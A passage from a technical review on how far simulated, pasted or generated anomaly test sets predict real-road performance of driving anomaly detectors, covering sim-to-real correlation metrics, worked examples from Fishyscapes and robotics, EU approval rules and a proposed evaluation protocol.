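Scores may also be inflated when the same generator makes the training and test images. RPL's AP on POC's Cityscapes test set rose from 88.4% to 94.3% when it trained on POC images instead of pasted objects, and on the Indian streets from 78.7% to 90.0%. On RoadAnomaly21, the same change lowered AP by 10 points. De Jorge and colleagues expected detectors trained on POC images to do best on the POC test sets. Part of the gain may come from learning what the generator's objects look like, just as detectors trained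 on pasted patches may have learned to spot seams. The BRAVO challenge avoided this problem by banning generated images from training.

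## What can a simulated test establish about a detector meant for real roads?

Simulated tests are most useful for finding a detector's weaknesses and least useful for estimating how often it will miss objects on real roads. Developers also use them to choose between methods and tune settings. Each use depends on a different assumption about how results on pasted, rendered or generated objects carry over to real roads, so the same test set can be good enough for one use and misleading for another.

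| Use | What has to be true | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | The detector fails because of the object or scene, not because of how the image was made | Sometimes, so each failure needs a control |
| Choosing between methods | The winner on artificial objects is also close to the best on photographs | Often for variants of one method, less often for unrelated methods |
| Tuning settings | The best setting on artificial objects is close to the best on photographs | Hardly tested |
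| Estimating the real miss rate | Artificial objects are as hard to detect as real ones, and each kind is as common in the test as on the road | Not for any of the sets compared here |

### The case for simulation

Some scenes are too dangerous to stage. In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) built a set of driving videos whose anomalies are events, such as a child running away from a parent or a thief snatching a bag. They used the CARLA simulator for every scene with children or coercion, and filmed only adults doing harmless things, such as dropping boxes on the road.

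Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Nguyen and colleagues made normal clips to match the anomalous ones, for example with the dog on a leash instead of running off. A detector that flags both clips is reacting to the dog or the scenery, not the event. But there are only 13 of these normal clips for 15 kinds of anomaly.

Rendering software also produces exact pixel labels, but it can't label everything. In SENSE-VAD, people marked the frame in which each anomaly begins because the simulator can't determine when a child who was walking ahead counts as running away.

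Simulated tests are also fast. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation programs on a small wheeled robot and in a 3D scan of the same room. The tests took 40.5 hours on the robot and less than a minute in the simulator.

A detector may learn what the simulator's images look like. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues added four anomalous and two normal clips of real scenes. But they pool these with the simulated clips into one score, and at most six of the 60 test clips are real, so a method could probably fail on all six without much effect on its score. The check also doesn't matter for the methods they tested, because even the best of the eleven has an area under the ROC curve of 57.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

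### Finding failures

A failure on a simulated test is informative if the detector would also fail on the real object. The most convincing failures are on easy tests. Softmax confidence, for example, does poorly on Fishyscapes Static, where the objects are large and the streets familiar. It does no better on the small photographed objects in Lost and Found.

But a detector can also fail because of how the images were made. Monte Carlo dropout in StreetHazards and Dirichlet DeepLab on Static may have failed for this reason, since both raised far fewer false alarms on photographs.

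A few controls can show whether a detector fails because of the object or because of how it was simulated. The team can run the detector on the same street without the object, on an ordinary car inserted in the same way, and on the same kind of object made by another technique. If the detector fails with only one technique, that technique is the likely cause. If it fails with all of them, a test with a real object on a closed road is worthwhile.

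Nguyen and colleagues show why the control matters even when a result looks good. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small model that answers questions about images, whether anything in a single frame was dangerous or unusual. It reported a danger in all 220 anomalous frames but also in all 80 normal ones, so its perfect recall was not evidence that it could tell them apart. The paper doesn't report results for real and simulated frames separately, so it's unclear whether the model would report dangers as often in ordinary real streets.

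One confirmed miss in a simulated test proves that a detector has a weakness, but a pass shows only that it can handle the objects, positions and image quality in that test. For example, the outlier head raises almost no false alarms on Static but many on Lost and Found.

A simulator can also lead a team to work on the wrong weakness first. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot arm on nine tabletop tasks, varying the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instructions and the objects. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout. The simulator REALM gave the same order, but in VLA-Arena, changes in layout hurt performance by far the most.

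### Choosing between methods

Roboticists have measured directly whether simulation picks the right method. Kadian and colleagues defined the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) for this purpose. If method i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²),

where s̄ and r̄ are the averages. This is Pearson's correlation. (Elsewhere, SRCC often stands for Spearman's rank correlation.)

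Under the settings of a 2019 navigation contest, the SRCC for success rate was only 0.18. Nearly every program almost always succeeded in the simulator, but success rates on the robot varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls it hit, which the programs had learned to use as a shortcut, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. A detector that finds pasted objects by their borders similarly exploits something that exists only in the test.

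Kadian and colleagues then tried different simulator settings and chose those with the highest SRCC. It rose to 0.844 without sliding and without the random movement errors meant to imitate the real robot, so the errors had made the simulator less predictive. But they chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same nine programs in the same room, so 0.844 is probably optimistic for new programs.

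The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how much real performance is lost when simulation ranks methods wrongly, which SRCC doesn't. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced it with SIMPLER, a simulator for robot arms. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains the calculation. For each method i, MMRV considers every method j that simulation and reality rank differently relative to i. The violation for i is the largest gap in real performance |rᵢ − rⱼ| among them, or zero if there are none. MMRV is the average violation over all methods, so swapping a good method with a bad one raises it much more than swapping two that are almost equally good.

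The eleven detectors that Blum and colleagues tested in 2019 can serve as an example, with Static as the simulation and Lost and Found as reality. The minimum-NLL detector is first on Static, with an AP of 4.3% on the photographs. Four detectors rank below it on Static but above it on the photographs, and the best of them is Dirichlet DeepLab with 34.3%, so its violation is 30.0 points. In order of their rank on Static, the eleven violations are 30.0, 29.6, 24.5, 24.0, 30.8, 31.3, 31.3, 1.2, 2.1, 2.1 and 1.0. They sum to 207.9, so

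MMRV = 207.9 / 11 ≈ 18.9 points of AP.

The same scores have a rank correlation of 0.65 but an SRCC of 0.09. Without Dirichlet DeepLab, SRCC rises to 0.57 and MMRV falls to about 3 points. That MMRV is still large because the remaining detectors score only 0.8% to 10.3% on the photographs.

Robotics results vary as widely as those for road anomalies:

| Source | Simulated test | Agreement with real robots |
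|---|---|---|
| *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) | CortexBench, a general benchmark | SRCC −0.475 |
| same | Simulation built to match the real setup | SRCC 0.895 |
| *MolmoSpaces* (2026) | Picking up objects | Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | SIMPLER | Spearman 0.40, MMRV 0.128 |
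| same | VLA-Arena | Spearman 0.58, MMRV 0.060 |
| same | REALM | Spearman 0.70, MMRV 0.030 |

The last three rows are averages over up to four kinds of scene change. They cover five robot-control models, with five real trials per condition. With five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes Spearman's coefficient by 0.1, so the differences between simulators are uncertain. MMRV is in units of success rate, which runs from 0 to 1.

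SIMPLER had reported strong correlations with real-world results, but for other robots and older control models. Good agreement for one set of methods doesn't show that a simulator will be reliable for another. The same caution applies to StreetHazards, where the ranking of twelve closely related variants nearly matched the ranking on photographs by AP, but not by false-alarm rate.

### Tuning settings

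Using a simulated test to tune a detector looks safer than using one to choose a method, because the candidates are all versions of the same detector. One example from Fishyscapes suggests that tuning can still go wrong, but the evidence is thin.

The two kNN detectors from 2019 both use a pixel's nearest training embeddings. Plain density measures how close they are, and relative class density also checks whether they belong to the predicted class. Blum and colleagues picked one network layer for each detector because searching every layer would take too long. According to their appendix, they picked the layer for class density using the public Static images and the layer for plain density using the public Lost and Found images. The table shows the AP for each layer, from early to late.

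| Layer | Class density, pasted objects | Plain density, photographed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Middle flow, unit 8 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Middle flow, unit 10 | 9.7 | – |
| Exit flow | **9.7** | 1.8 |
| ASPP (combines several scales) | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Decoder, first | 2.8 | **3.8** |
| Decoder, second | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The chosen layers are in bold. The earlier layers are best on the pasted objects and the later ones on the photographs. For the five layers with both scores, the rank correlation between the two is −0.8. On the hidden images, the class-density detector scored 15.8% on Static and 0.8% on Lost and Found; random scores would give 0.3% on Lost and Found.

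This evidence is only suggestive, because the two columns belong to different detectors and the reversal may come from their formulas rather than the images. Blum and colleagues don't report class density by layer on photographs, and every other layer might have done just as badly. The detector is also weak on pasted objects, where it is about level with softmax entropy. The account of the tuning is inconsistent too, because the main text of the journal version names Lost and Found as the set for choosing the kNN layer and makes no exception for class density. A proper test would tune the same detector once on each set and compare both versions on new photographs.

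Blum and colleagues checked that their parameter searches gave consistent results on different random versions of the pasted validation set. This rules out luck in the choice of objects, but all the versions share the same streets and pasting procedure. The researchers write that photographs are especially important for tuning because they prevent overfitting to synthetic image processing.

The alarm threshold is the riskiest setting to tune on artificial objects, because it depends on the values of the scores and not only on their order. FPR95 doesn't reveal this problem because it uses a new threshold for each test set. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 catches 95% of pasted pixels, but real objects score 0.2 lower on average. The detector might still score every object above the road, giving a perfect AP, but miss most of the real objects at that threshold.

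### Estimating the real miss rate

A detector's miss rate on real roads is an average over the kinds of object there, weighted by how often a car meets each kind. Suppose a detector misses 5% of large animals and 40% of small debris. In a simulated test with equal numbers of both, it misses 22.5% of objects. If nine in ten objects on real roads are debris and the rest are large animals, it misses 36.5% there, so the test underestimates the real miss rate even if it simulates each object perfectly.

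These test sets do not sample objects by how often they appear on real roads. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating SENSE-VAD as evidence of how common real anomalies are, or using it as the only training data for a safety system. As an example of how real roads differ from any list of scenarios, they cite Waymo's recall of nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026, after some had driven into closed motorway construction zones. It was Waymo's second recall in just over a month.

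Photographs alone don't solve the problem, because they show too few different objects. If a detector finds all of n randomly chosen objects, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. The public images of Lost and Found show seven different objects. A detector that found all seven could still miss up to 35% of objects, even if the seven were a random sample of what lies on roads. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 objects.

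Simulation can help estimate a detector's real miss rate if some of the simulated scenes are also recreated with real objects. Suppose a detector misses the object in 10% of 5,000 simulated scenes, and a team recreates 100 of those scenes. In these 100, the detector misses 12 objects in simulation and 20 in reality, including 10 that it misses in both. The real miss rate is 8 points higher in the matched scenes, so the corrected estimate is 18%, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. The 100 real scenes alone would give 20%, with a standard error of 4 points, so the 5,000 simulated scenes add very little precision in this example.

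If simulation and reality had disagreed in only one of the 100 scenes, the standard error would be about 1 point. The simulated scenes are useful only when the detector fails on the same objects in both versions, and a team needs the real scenes to know this. The matched scenes must also be a fair sample of the roads in question.

### What regulators ask of virtual tests

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval to sell a vehicle model, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the conditions for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it allows simulation as part of the evidence if the simulation tools pass a credibility assessment. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their code and data are correct, how well trained the users are, and whether the tools suit their purpose. UNECE, the United Nations commission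 whose vehicle forum writes rules for many countries, listed the same five properties in its 2022 guidelines for validating automated driving.

The simulation's accuracy matters most for anomaly detection. Manufacturers have to compare simulated results with physical ones and justify how closely they need to match. They can do this for parts of the toolchain, such as a camera model, as well as for the whole system.

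The approval process would not normally catch a ranking reversal, because it covers one finished vehicle and not the detectors that its developers rejected because of a simulated test. A developer could have rejected the better detector years earlier without breaking any rule.

Requiring simulated scores to be close to real ones could still limit ranking errors. If every detector's simulated score is within ε of its real score, simulation can only reverse the order of two detectors whose real scores differ by less than 2ε. Suppose A is better than B in reality but worse in simulation. A's real score is at most ε above its simulated score, and B's is at most ε below, so the real gap must be smaller than 2ε. The minimum-NLL detector's AP is nearly 58 points higher on Static than on Lost and Found, a difference that no sensible ε would allow.

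But the check only works if the manufacturer compares the detector's output on unfamiliar objects. Even if the camera model reproduces ordinary cars and road surfaces well and the vehicle brakes at the right distance, the manufacturer may still not know how the detector reacts to a simulated mattress. The check can also reject a useful test set, because a set that inflates scores may still rank the detectors correctly.

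### A defensible protocol

A team that wants to rely on artificial anomalies could proceed as follows.

1. State the decision and the acceptable loss in advance, for example "choose a detector whose AP on photographs is at most 3 points below the best".
2. Collect a photographed anchor set, with objects of the sizes and in the positions that matter for the car. Use one part to adjust the artificial images and another to measure agreement, so that the team doesn't repeat the weakness in the SRCC tuning by Kadian and colleagues. A second, independent photographed set shows how much two real tests disagree.
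3. Add ordinary objects to every artificial set by exactly the same steps as the anomalies, including placement and colour. They should not come from the detector's training images, as the blended inliers in Fishyscapes Web do.
4. Make the anomalies in at least two ways, such as pasting and inpainting, and on more than one city's streets. Pasting borders and generator textures are different cues, so a detector that exploits one of them should change rank between the sets.
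5. Report the rank correlation, MMRV and the loss from choosing the artificial winner, each with an interval. To get the interval, resample whole scenes and detectors, because neighbouring pixels and frames are nearly copies of each other. SENSE-VAD has 540,888 frames but only 108 clips.
6. Recalculate everything with each detector left out in turn. If one detector changes the answer, as Dirichlet DeepLab does, report both results.

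A reasonable rule is to rely on the artificial result alone only when the new detector is a variant of a method already in the anchor comparison, the same detector wins on every kind of artificial image, and the upper end of the interval for the loss is below the acceptable limit. Otherwise the team should use the artificial images only to draw up a shortlist, and choose from it using photographs.

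Shortlisting detectors by their scores on artificial objects can exclude the one that does best on photographs. In the two later Fishyscapes leaderboards, the best detector on photographs is second on Static, so a shortlist of two would have included it. In the 2019 table, however, the best detector on photographs, Dirichlet DeepLab, is seventh of eleven on Static. A shortlist of three would have missed it, and the best AP on Lost and Found would have been 9.8% instead of 34.3%. Detectors that work in a new way, as Dirichlet DeepLab did, should therefore be tested on photographs whatever their score on artificial objects.
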